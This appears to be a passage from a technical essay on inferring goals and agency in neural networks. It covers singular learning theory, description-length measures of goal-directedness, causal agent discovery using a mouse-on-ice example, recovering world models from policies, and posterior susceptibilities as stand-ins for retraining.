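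R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

The sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of distributions, so that every distribution the network can compute lies within a tolerance ε of a grid point. They then give each grid point a codeword of length

log(total volume of weights / volume of weights within ε of that grid point).

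Distributions that many weight settings compute get short codewords. With a coarse grid, the distribution sent fits the data less well, which lengthens the second part by up to about nε. A very fine grid wastes codeword length on differences too small to detect with n examples. The best tolerance is proportional to 1/n, and by the volume law the codeword length is then λ log n. For n = 100 and a tolerance of 0.01, the codewords for the examples u² and u² + v² are 2.30 and 4.85 nats long, equal to their rarities.

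With 1,000 weights and a million examples, the classical λ of 500 gives about 6,900 nats, while a network with λ = 50 gives about 690. The theorem assumes independent examples, a true distribution that the network can represent, and a minimum probability for every outcome. It also measures error as a divergence between probability distributions, so for an agent it would apply most directly to a code for the agent's moves, not to its regret.

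The code in this theorem uses the network's architecture as its language, whereas Kosoy's K allows any program. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect the two. The *Solomonoff distribution* M gives a string of data a probability by adding 2^−ℓ for each program of length ℓ that outputs it. Troiani and Murfet build a single program that picks weights at random from the prior, to greater and greater precision, while it generates data from the corresponding model. The probability it gives to any dataset agrees with the average over all weights to within a factor of about 5.2. Since M includes this program,

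−log M(data) ≤ nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where w₀ is the best setting of the weights.

This is only an upper bound, because a completely different program might describe the data more briefly. It is still relevant to Kosoy's measure, in which a policy's description length limits its score. A low λ suggests a short description and therefore a low ceiling on g. Making this rigorous would require relating the length of a code for n recorded moves, which Troiani and Murfet's result covers, to the length of a program for the whole policy, which K measures.

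### Compressing real networks

Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether LLC estimates track how far actual networks can be compressed. They used Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, which have saved copies from many points in training. For each copy, they increased the compression until the loss had risen by a set amount. The compression methods included quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and factorization, which replaces large matrices with products of smaller ones. Models with higher estimated LLCs were generally less compressible. For quantization, the relationship between the LLC and the compressibility in bits was linear over a large part of training.

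Nobody knows the true LLC of a large language model, so Urdshals and colleagues regard compressibility as an independent check on LLC estimates. The check is useful, but compressibility and the estimates could agree because both reflect curvature, even if neither captures the exponent in the theorem. Rounding moves the weights a short distance, and the loss rises most when much of that movement is along sharply curved directions. Curvature also accounted for almost all of Ji and colleagues' corrected LLC estimates.

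Finding a goal requires comparing the length of a network's description with the length of a reward, and even a perfect measure of compressibility would give only the first. A network that makes the mouse walk in circles has a short description, but a reward for walking in exactly those circles is just as long, so it saves nothing. Low complexity rules out a high score on Kosoy's measure, but high complexity doesn't guarantee one. A network that has memorized 120 random moves needs about 240 bits, and any reward that singles out those moves will usually need about as many. AlphaGo's network also takes many bits to describe, but its goal takes few. Only the length of the reward distinguishes these two networks, and it can't be computed from the loss geometry.

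### The reward and the planner

A short reward explains a policy only together with a *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward into actions. The formulas above fix the planner by assuming that the system tries to get more utility. With people, who make systematic mistakes, we have to infer the planner too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that any policy is then compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because for any reward, some planner fits its behaviour in all of them.

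Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward that produces the policy does not reliably identify the correct pair, because three degenerate pairs are always about as simple as any other. In the first, a perfectly rational planner maximizes a reward for doing exactly what the agent does. In the second, a perfectly irrational planner minimizes the negative of that reward. In the third, the planner ignores the reward and outputs the policy, so the reward can be zero everywhere. Each pair is only a small constant longer than the policy, and no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces it. The correct pair is therefore not significantly simpler, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for humans it is probably longer, because it also has to separate biases from values. Choosing the wrong pair could matter a great deal, since the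 first two have opposite rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, for instance about what counts as a mistake, and that these cannot be derived from behaviour alone.

Kosoy's measure avoids the degenerate pairs because a high score requires a large difference between two lengths instead of a small total. She notes that a reward for doing exactly what π does typically fails because it is about as long as π. It follows from her formula that the other two pairs also fail. If the utility is zero everywhere, every policy does equally well, including the shortest. If the utility is the negative of that reward, π does as badly as possible, so every policy does at least as well. The score is about zero or below in all three cases.

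This is a good reply to the argument about simplicity, but it still assumes that the agent is trying to succeed. The formula makes this assumption when it rules out the irrational planner by counting only policies that achieve *at least* as much utility. The assumption is easier to defend for a network trained to increase a reward than for a person, although training may have left the network with a different goal.

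Even with the premise, the goal may not be unique. Kosoy conjectured that if two computable utility functions make the same policy optimal, they must agree locally, apart from scale and an added constant. A commenter suggested that changing a utility function in situations the policy never reaches could leave the policy optimal, and Kosoy accepted that the conjecture as stated was false. Other versions may still hold.

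The formula may also pick the wrong goal for an imperfect agent. A commenter on *PreDCA* compares two goals that a person might have: happiness as measured by certain chemicals in the brain, and the fuller happiness that the person would endorse on reflection. An average person's behaviour may serve both about equally well, and the chemical version is probably shorter to describe, so the formula would rank it higher, even though the person might be pursuing the fuller goal and often failing. Similarly, a mouse that takes a roundabout route to the corner could be a poor planner that wants the corner or a good one that wants something along the way.

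## The causal definition of an agent and the interventions it requires

An experiment could distinguish these two mice by removing whatever lies along the roundabout route, giving each mouse time to learn that it has gone, and checking whether the route changes. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently, and they rely on experiments like this. Their test does not count the rock that blocks a pipe as an agent. It also works for a system that makes a single two-way choice, for which comparing agents with devices leaves the odds even.

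### A mouse on ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right without seeing where the cheese is. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse receives a utility of 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

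If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. Let p be the probability of landing on the chosen side and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. The probability of getting the cheese is higher by (2p − 1)(2q − 1) for choosing right than for choosing left, so left becomes the better choice if exactly one of p and q falls below 1/2.

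A *causal graph* has an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first while holding everything else fixed changes the second. Here the mouse's choice D affects its position X, which affects its utility U, so the graph is D → X → U. These three are *object-level variables*, which take a new value on every run. Each also has a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, which is the rule that sets its value. D̃ is the mouse's policy, X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice (p), and Ũ is the rule that turns positions into cheese (q). A *mechanised causal graph* shows both kinds of variable and any arrows between them.

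Pushing the mouse to the right on one run is an intervention on X, and the mouse has no chance to adapt to it. Replacing the ice for every run intervenes on X̃. If the new ice usually carries the mouse to the side it didn't choose, a mouse that learns from experience will start choosing left, so the graph needs an arrow from X̃ to D̃. This arrow leads from the consequences back to the choice, the reverse of the object-level arrows, and the definition depends on arrows of this kind.

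### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

Kenton and colleagues' discovery algorithm starts with a list of variables that doesn't say which are decisions or goals. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter fixes all the others, sets the first to two different values and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. The algorithm repeats this test with different settings of the other variables until the distribution changes or it has tried every setting. The mouse example has six variables, counting mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test.

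With q fixed at 0.9, lowering p from 0.75 to 0.25 makes the mouse switch from right to left, so the algorithm draws an arrow from X̃ to D̃. With p fixed at 0.75, lowering q from 0.9 to 0.1 has the same effect, so the algorithm also draws an arrow from Ũ to D̃. Forcing the mouse to go left every time changes neither the ice nor the cheese, so no arrow leads from D̃ to another mechanism.

The changes have to be large enough to alter the optimal choice. If p falls only to 0.6, choosing right still gives a 58% chance of cheese, so an optimal mouse still chooses right. An experimenter who tried only small changes would wrongly conclude that the mouse ignores the ice.

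The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse might want only the cheese, or it might also want to be on the right for its own sake. To find out, the experimenter cuts the link from position to cheese, for example by giving the mouse cheese on half the runs wherever it lands. A mouse that wanted only cheese would stop adapting to changes in the ice, because its position would no longer affect whether it got cheese. A mouse that kept adapting to land on the right would want that position for its own sake. The utility U has no further effects to cut, so the arrow from Ũ passes this test automatically.

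Another intervention tests whether the mouse responds to the cheese's likely location because of its choice's effects. The experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the side where the mouse lands is independent of its choice. A mouse that chooses for the sake of cheese then stops responding to where the cheese is likely to be. If its choices still depended on the cheese's likely location, something other than their consequences would be driving them.

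An arrow that passes both tests is a *terminal* arrow. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. In the example, the only terminal arrow runs from Ũ to D̃, so the mouse's choice is a decision, the cheese is what it wants, and its position is only a means. MEG can't separate means from ends. MEG also requires the experimenter to propose a utility function, while the causal definition only requires them to include the right variable in the list.

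### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions. One is that the experimenter can set any variable to any deterministic function of the variables that influence it. Another is that agents respond to every intervention by choosing a policy that maximizes expected utility in every situation. They must also break ties consistently. When the mouse's choice doesn't affect which side it lands on, left and right are equally good, and a mouse that switched between them arbitrarily would seem to be responding to the cheese.

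The theorem also assumes that only decisions have terminal arrows leading into their mechanisms, and that each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues show that the last assumption can fail when a robot assists a human and the two share one utility. The algorithm then treats them as one agent.

For neural networks, the assumption of optimal responses is the hardest to meet. A retrained network may fail to find the best policy, or may end up with a different policy because of randomness in training, even if the environment hasn't changed. An experimenter would therefore have to train several networks at each setting and compare the resulting distributions of policies. Under weaker conditions, the algorithm still finds decisions but may also mislabel other variables as decisions. Those conditions still require that the list include the utility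 or a variable on the path to it, and that the interventions change the system's best policy in a way the system can respond to.

### Why a frozen policy is generally not an agent

A network with fixed weights and no memory can't adapt when something like new ice changes the effects of its actions, so Kenton and colleagues generally count the training process as an agent but not the trained policy. They compare such a policy to a thermostat. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. Kenton and colleagues see this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

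In the mechanised graph, a weight file gives the value of one variable, D̃, at one setting of the others. An arrow into D̃ means that its value would differ at some other setting. Suppose one program trains the mouse's network by reward, and another writes out the same weights whatever the ice is like. On the original ice they produce identical files, but only the training program would produce a different file on reversed ice. So no analysis of the file alone can determine whether the causal definition applies to the process that produced it.

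Including the training process can also hide the goal that a network has learned. This follows from the definition but is not a published result. Suppose training rewards the mouse for reaching cheese that is always in the top-left corner, and the trained network heads for that corner wherever the cheese is. If an experimenter moves the cheese to another corner and retrains, the new network will go there instead, so the algorithm classifies the training process as pursuing cheese. Applied to the frozen network, the algorithm finds no agent. Neither result shows that this network heads for the top-left corner, which is the behaviour that matters in deployment. In the terms used by Langosco and colleagues, the experiment identifies the intended objective and can miss the behavioural one.

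In the discussion of a summary by Kenton and colleagues, Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, distinguishes systems that inherit their agency from "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. On Kenton and colleagues' account, a spinal reflex inherits its agency from evolution, because it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. Humans are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt describes these ideas as only half developed.

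### Policies that adapt within a run

A network with fixed weights can behave like a proper agent if it has a memory or receives messages about its environment. Suppose training uses normal ice (p = 0.75) and reversed ice (p = 0.25) equally often, and the mouse gets several tries in each run. Landing on the side it chose triples the odds that the ice is normal, and landing on the other side divides them by three. A network that learned to track these odds would change its choices within one run on reversed ice, without any change to its weights. Language models can adapt more flexibly. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective* that these models can learn some things from their prompts.

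Whether such a network qualifies as an agent depends on what we call its policy. If the policy is the complete rule from everything the network has observed to its next action, the weights fix it and it never changes. If the policy is the rule the network follows once it has learned about the ice, it does change. The second reading seems better, because we could also describe a human by one fixed rule from a lifetime of experience to actions, and Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents. Their definition requires the system to become aware of the intervention but doesn't specify how.

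On this reading, a network can be an agent with respect to some changes and not others. The network that adapts to reversed ice may behave as before if the cheese moves, because the cheese never moved in training. MacDermott and Fox's group treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and which changes to the environment or to its goals it can handle. For example, a person adapts to cold by putting on a coat much faster than a species does by growing thicker fur, which may take many generations.

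Roman Leventov, another participant in the discussion, objects that the formalism handles such systems badly. Kenton and colleagues treat a mechanism as constant within a run, but an agent that can reflect may change its policy after a single event. The graph would then need an arrow from the object-level event to the policy. An experimenter can partly avoid this problem by announcing the change before the run starts and measuring the policy that follows. This still requires interventions but no retraining, so it takes far less compute than an experiment on the training process.

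### What a weight file leaves out

The algorithm's answer depends on the list of variables it is given. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, say that it finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". One of their examples has three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three on the list, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. Dropping only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while dropping only the correctness of the readings makes the thermometer the goal.

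The same happens inside a training process. In *actor–critic* training, an actor chooses actions that a critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward that each action will bring. The algorithm finds two agents with different utilities if the list of variables includes the critic's predictions, but only one if the list leaves out some of the variables. We can therefore know that a training process is an agent without knowing how many agents it contains or what each of them pursues.

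Ryan Carey raises a more basic difficulty in the discussion of the summary. A physical system doesn't come divided into policies and other mechanisms, so someone has to decide, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replies that repetition provides a natural division. If a system repeatedly picks one of several slot machines, its policy in the second round depends on what it picked and won in the first. Leaving the first round's events out of the graph turns this dependence into a direct arrow from the payout rule to the policy, which is what the algorithm looks for. This is a good answer for systems that learn from round to round, such as a network in training, but a frozen network without memory has no such dependence.

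The experimenter must also be able to carry out the interventions. This is easy in a simulated grid, where the experimenter can edit the ice or disconnect the cheese from the mouse's position. It would be much harder to change how millions of people respond to a language model's answers, let alone make their responses independent of what it writes.

Finally, the system needs a way to learn of the change, through retraining, memory or a message. If the network's only input is a picture of the grid, and slippery ice looks like any other floor, it can't detect the change before it moves. A mouse that keeps choosing right on reversed ice may have no interest in cheese, or it may not know that the ice has changed. Everitt concedes that running the algorithm on everything in an environment isn't possible yet, and says its main value is in clarifying concepts through an experiment that is possible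 in principle. In singular learning theory, the posterior's response to slightly different data might substitute for retraining.

### Recovering the environment from a policy

The missing environment model may be easier to get, because a policy that does well in many circumstances seems to require knowledge of how the world works. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that some optimal controller of a system is a deterministic function of the system's state. People often take this result, the *good regulator theorem*, to show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. The theorem is weaker than that, because the function could be constant, as with a mouse that always goes right.

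In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result about policies that adapt without retraining when told how the environment has changed. The changes are *local interventions*, which set, shift or flip a variable regardless of the other variables' values, and random mixtures of these. If a policy is optimal under all of them, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. This holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on how the variables are distributed, and the exceptions require finely tuned numbers.

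The proof works by finding the point at which the policy is indifferent between two actions. Suppose a lamp may influence where the cheese is, and a mouse on firm ground gets the cheese if it picks the correct side. The mouse sees neither the lamp nor the cheese, but we tell it what we are going to do. With probability t, we switch the lamp on and leave the cheese alone, and otherwise we put the cheese on the left. If the cheese is on the right with unknown probability r when the lamp is on, its overall probability of being on the right is tr. An optimal mouse chooses right once tr exceeds 1/2. If we raise t gradually and the mouse switches at t = 0.625, then r = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. A similar procedure with the lamp off might give 0.3, and the difference between 0.8 and 0.3 would show that the lamp influences where the cheese is.

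If the policy has some regret, the recovered probabilities contain errors, and weak causal links may go undetected. When the regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under these changes. For this class of tasks, adapting well is therefore equivalent to having the information in a causal model.

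The theorem requires that we already know the variables and the utility function, and that the policy performs well under interventions on every variable in the environment. It also covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect any environment variable that affects the utility. This rules out most reinforcement learning tasks and the mouse on ice, whose choice affects its position. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, because they use the restriction mainly to simplify the proofs.

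### Querying a policy with different goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) removes that restriction by changing the goal instead of the environment. The policy receives a goal as part of its input. A goal may be to reach a certain state at the next step or eventually, to complete a sequence of such subgoals, or to complete any one of several sequences. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the policy, with fixed transition probabilities and a path from any state to any other. The policy counts as competent if, for every goal with up to n subgoals in a row, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable.

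They show how to extract the transition probabilities by asking such a policy to choose between two goals. Suppose we want to know p for the icy mouse, which can now return to the middle after every move. It will make 20 attempts to go right, and we offer it two ways to succeed:

- go left first, and then land on the right in at most k of the 20 attempts;
- go right first, and then land on the right in more than k of them.

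The mouse's first move shows which it treats as more likely. With p = 0.75, the probability of more than 14 successes is 62%, so at k = 14 a good mouse goes right first. At k = 15 it goes left first, because the probability of 15 or fewer successes is 59%. The mouse switches at the median number of successes, and the estimate of p is (15 − ½)/20 = 0.725, close to the true value. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the transitions.

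Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The 20 attempts amount to 41 subgoals. At p = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.10 for n = 41 and 0.01 for n = 4,001. At n = 4,001, the bound is still only 0.03 for a mouse that succeeds a tenth as often as it could (δ = 0.9). Moderate reliability at very long tasks therefore requires an accurate model of the world.

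The result doesn't apply to a policy that is competent only at goals it must achieve on the next step. If such a policy goes right to reach the right-hand square, this shows only that going right is at least as good as going left. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy of this kind places no limits on any individual transition probability, because if all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whatever those effects were.

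They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. With sequences of up to 600 subgoals, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. The method worked on average even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. However, these agents planned with an explicit model learned from their experience. The experiment therefore shows that the queries can recover a model that is already there, and it is weaker evidence about networks trained without one.

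### What a recovered model would provide

The network that seeks cheese in the grid doesn't take a goal as input, so we can't query it this way. Richens and colleagues describe a triangle of environment, goal and policy, in which any two determine the third under suitable conditions. Planning finds a policy from a model of the environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and a model, and their procedure finds a model from a policy and its goals. If we have neither the network's goal nor a model of its environment, the weights supply only the policy, which is one of the two parts needed.

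Language models are better candidates because they accept instructions, but most don't observe the full state of their environment, and their outputs are partly random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses both conditions. However, the method works best on systems that competently pursue whatever goal we give them. Such systems have little opportunity to pursue goals of their own, except when several ways of following an instruction are equally good.

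Checking that a policy is competent also requires knowing what the best policy would achieve, which depends on the environment. With only the weights, we can run the queries and get a set of probabilities, but we can't be sure that they describe the real environment. Richens and colleagues show that if a policy is competent according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that world model, including its mistakes. This would be useful for attributing beliefs to a system, but MEG needs the real environment, so a mistaken world model could give the wrong score.

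The theorem shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, not that the network plans with one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Finding out whether a network represents and uses such a model requires examining its activations, for example with probes.

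A correct transition model may also not be enough for the causal definition. Suppose the lamp and the cheese both change at every step, and one influences the other. As Richens and colleagues point out, the transition probabilities are almost always compatible with either direction of influence, so we couldn't tell from them whether the cheese would respond if someone took control of the lamp. The 2024 theorem shows how to recover the direction, but only from a policy that already adapts to such interventions. Even with a full causal model of the icy grid, we could only simulate what a given policy would do on reversed ice. To find out whether the mouse would have adopted a different policy there, we would have to train it on that ice or find a way to tell it about the change.

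## How far the posterior's response to changed data can replace an intervention

Training a mouse on reversed ice would show what it learns there, but this requires building the changed environment and training again, and the causal algorithm needs many such runs. Singular learning theory provides a way to predict, with less computation, how the posterior over a network's weights would shift if the data changed slightly. The prediction uses only draws from the posterior for the original data.

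### A response computed from existing draws

Suppose we replace a small fraction h of the training data, which come from a distribution q, with data from another distribution q′. Write ⟨f⟩_h for the average of an observable f(w) under the resulting posterior. Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility of f to this change as

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨f⟩_h/dh, taken at h = 0.

(Their paper writes φ for the observable, which here stands for the prior.)

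The average loss on the mixed data is L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the loss of w on q′ minus its loss on q. The new posterior is therefore the old one with the density of each w multiplied by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), up to a constant. So

⟨f⟩_h = ⟨f · exp(−nβhΔL)⟩ / ⟨exp(−nβhΔL)⟩,

where the averages on the right use the old posterior. Differentiating this fraction at h = 0 gives −nβ(⟨fΔL⟩ − ⟨f⟩⟨ΔL⟩). The expression in brackets is the covariance of f and ΔL, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. Dividing by nβ gives

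χ = −Cov[f, ΔL].

For example, suppose a mouse was trained with the cheese always in the top-left corner, and sampling near its trained network produces four networks, all perfect on the training episodes. When the cheese is in the bottom-right corner, they reach it with probabilities f of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. We use regret as the loss and ignore the discount for extra steps. Regret is then 1 − f on the new episodes and 0 on the old ones, so ΔL is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The average of fΔL is 0.175 and the product of the averages is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the covariance is −0.0125 and χ = 0.0125. At nβ = 100, the average of f rises by 1.25 per unit of h, so moving the cheese in 1% of episodes (h = 0.01) should raise it from 0.25 to 0.2625. Reweighting the four networks directly gives the same figure to four decimal places.

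This calculation requires no retraining, because we run networks that we already have on the new episodes and check whether those that do well there also tend to have a high f. The method therefore depends on differences among nearby networks. If all four had reached the cheese with probability 0.25, the covariance would be zero, and so would the predicted response.

The identity comes from physics, where it is loosely called the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) illustrates it with a simulated magnet, a 20 × 20 grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. A wall with one small gap divides the grid in half. At moderate temperatures, a spin in the left half covaried more than 25 times as strongly with the rest of that half as with the right half. The identity implies that a weak magnetic field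 applied to that spin would affect the two halves in the same ratio. Elliott and Murfet could therefore tell which side of the wall the spin was on without applying a field or looking at the layout.

The same draws can be used to estimate the response to many different changes in the data. Baker and colleagues calculate a susceptibility for each training example, the response to a slight increase in that example's share of the data. The response to any other mixture is an average of these, weighted by how often each example occurs in it. Elliott and Murfet (2026) prove in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* that estimates from a finite dataset converge to the true susceptibility as the dataset grows. The proof concerns averages under the exact posterior for that dataset, so it does not cover errors from inaccurate sampling, which Ji and colleagues found to be a serious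 problem in a large language model.

*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (Plummer, 2026) derives a similar identity for a change in the inverse temperature β, and recommends observables that depend only on the function the weights compute. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the value of such an observable. The probability of reaching the cheese is one such observable, as is any other property of the policy.

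### Changed data in place of a changed mechanism

Under the causal definition, goal-directedness depends on whether a system's policy would differ if some mechanism in its world were different. One possible translation into susceptibilities treats the changed data distribution as the altered mechanism, an observable of the policy as the mechanism that responds, and a nonzero susceptibility as a causal arrow between them. This translation is derived from the two definitions and does not seem to have been published. It assumes that the posterior is a fair model of how the network learned.

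Published work contains the components of the translation. In their paper on the regret landscape, Elliott and colleagues suggest varying the reward or the starting arrangements and measuring how posterior averages respond. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) do this for starting arrangements in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, and also define susceptibilities for changes to the reward and to the rules of the environment. Their observable is the regret from varying one component of the network while the rest stays frozen, which links the susceptibility to that component's LLC. They note that the covariance formula also holds for other observables, including action probabilities, which the causal translation needs.

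The mouse on ice is simple enough to work out in full. On normal ice it gets the cheese with probability 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left, and on reversed ice the two figures swap. Suppose that its network has a single weight, a, which is the probability of choosing right, and that the prior is uniform between 0 and 1. Regret is 0.4(1 − a) on normal ice and 0.4a on reversed ice, so the difference is 0.8a − 0.4. With a itself as the observable, the identity gives

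χ = −0.8 Var[a].

At nβ = 100, the posterior on normal ice is proportional to exp(−40(1 − a)), so a has mean 0.975 and variance 1/1,600, which gives χ = −0.0005. If a fraction h of runs took place on reversed ice, the predicted mean of a would be 0.975 − 0.05h. The negative sign is correct because a mouse that meets more reversed ice should choose right less often. In this case, the calculation finds the same arrow from the ice to the policy that the causal algorithm finds by retraining.

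### Starting states, rewards and dynamics

How much information this takes, besides the weights and the training records, depends on what changes.

Changes to the starting states are the easiest to handle. If an arrangement of mouse and cheese began 2% of the recorded episodes and would begin 3% of the new ones, each of its records counts 1.5 times. This reweighting requires no knowledge of how the environment works. In the icy example, it covers a change in where the cheese usually is, if the records show the cheese's position. But reweighting can't supply arrangements that never occurred. If the cheese was always in the top-left corner, someone has to place it elsewhere and record new episodes, as was assumed in the calculation with the four networks. The network still doesn't need retraining, but the experimenter needs access to the environment.

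A new reward requires relabelling each recorded trajectory with what it would have earned under that reward. The importance weights stay the same, because neither the policies nor the environment has changed. The experimenter also has to find the new best attainable reward, which is the baseline for measuring regret. The exact susceptibility doesn't depend on this baseline, since it is the same for every w and adding a constant to ΔL leaves a covariance unchanged, but the baseline does affect the noise in an estimate. With a finite set of records, the importance weights might average 1.1 for one network and 0.9 for another. A baseline of 1 then contributes 1.1 to the estimated regret of the first and 0.9 to that of the second, and the estimate is accurate only if the rewards in the records offset this difference.

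Relabelling also fails when the records don't cover the new goal. If a mouse always went to the top-left corner, the records contain few visits to the bottom right, so a reward for going there would give almost every trajectory a score of zero. If the new reward is for reaching the top-left corner, where the cheese always was, no trajectory's score changes. Every susceptibility to this change is then zero, so the calculation can't separate the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner.

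A change in the dynamics, the rules that link actions to their effects, requires the most information because the environment's probabilities no longer cancel from the importance weights. If we use records from normal ice to estimate regret on reversed ice, each move on which the mouse landed on its chosen side multiplies the record's weight by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, and each slip multiplies it by 3. The experimenter has to know both probabilities, and ten slips in a row would multiply the weight by about 59,000. If the experimenter records new trajectories on reversed ice instead, the environment's probabilities cancel again, but the experimenter has to intervene on the environment and avoids only the retraining.

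The causal definition depends most on how a system adapts when the effects of its actions change, and the existing records are least useful for those changes.

### Small changes and nearby weights

Even with all this information, a susceptibility tells us only how fast a posterior average starts to change as the data changes. For the mouse on ice, we can compare the straight-line prediction from that initial rate with the exact posterior average.

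| Share of runs on reversed ice | Best choice | Exact average probability of "right" | Prediction from the susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | right | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 10% | right | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| 40% | right | 87.5% | 95.5% |
| 50% | either | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| 60% | left | 12.5% | 94.5% |
| 100% | left | 2.5% | 92.5% |

The prediction is good at 10% but useless by 50%, where the best choice changes. From the susceptibility alone, an experimenter would expect a mouse trained entirely on reversed ice to keep going right.

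The table also shows that the two methods detect different things. An optimal mouse keeps choosing right until half the runs are on reversed ice, so the causal algorithm finds no response to a smaller change. The posterior average responds even to a small change, because choosing left becomes a smaller mistake. Suppose instead that the cheese is worth half as much on some runs. Right remains the best choice however many runs this affects, so the causal algorithm finds no arrow. But choosing left again becomes a smaller mistake, and the susceptibility is −0.2 Var[a], a quarter of its value for reversed ice. Raising nβ shrinks both responses in the same proportion, so it doesn't help to separate them. A nonzero susceptibility can therefore come from a change that would never alter the best policy.

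One remedy is to change the data in small steps and compute the response at each step. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) derives the susceptibility at any point along a family of data distributions, using the posterior for that point. Adding up the responses from 0% to 100% reversed ice would give the exact column of the table. But each step needs fresh draws from a new posterior, and a sampler that reduces the changed regret does much the same computation as training, so this method saves less computation the further the data move from the original.

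The posterior in the table covers every value of a, but researchers sample from one held close to the trained weights. Suppose the trained mouse always goes right, and the pull towards its weight has strength γ = 1,000, which lets the value of a stray by about 0.03. The average probability of "right" is then 98.5% on normal ice. When every run is on reversed ice, it is still 95.4%, compared with 2.5% without the pull. Reweighting the four networks in the grid cannot raise the average chance of reaching the cheese above 0.4, the highest value among the draws, although a network trained on the new episodes could reach it every time.

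Elliott and Murfet saw the same effect in their simulated magnet. At low temperatures the simulation got stuck with nearly all spins pointing one way, so the estimated covariances collapsed. The true distribution, however, includes both directions and has large covariances. They compare this to sampling around a single trained network.

The translation also assumes a learning process that may not be the real one. The causal definition distinguishes a program that trained on the ice from one that outputs the same weights regardless, but the susceptibilities are the same for both. The calculation uses only the weights, the records and the regret, so it describes how an idealized learner near those weights would respond to changed data.

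### Why the response does not reveal the network's goal

Finding an arrow is only part of the causal algorithm. To distinguish what a mouse wants from what it uses as a means, the experimenter also cuts the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, then checks whether the mouse still adapts to the ice. Susceptibilities provide no equivalent test of the network.

We could try to imitate the intervention by computing the susceptibility in a world where the mouse gets cheese on half the runs wherever it lands. Every policy then earns the same average reward on either kind of ice, so ΔL is the same for every w and its covariance with any observable is zero. We would conclude for every network that the mouse adapts to the ice only to get cheese, even if the network had come to favour the right-hand side for its own sake. The posterior weights parameters by the reward that the experimenter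 put into the formula, regardless of the trained network's goals.

Learning systems of every kind respond to their data, so such a response does not by itself show that a system has goals. The slope of a line fitted to house prices would change if the prices did, so its susceptibility is not zero. Baker and colleagues measured such responses in a language model with about 3 million weights by shifting its training text towards computer code or legal documents. The model's 16 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, responded in different ways, which helped to identify their roles.

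On the causal account, the learning process that fits a line or a language model may count as an agent whose goal is low error. A response to changed data is evidence that this process adapts, but it does not show whether the finished network pursues a goal.

### Changing the data and retraining

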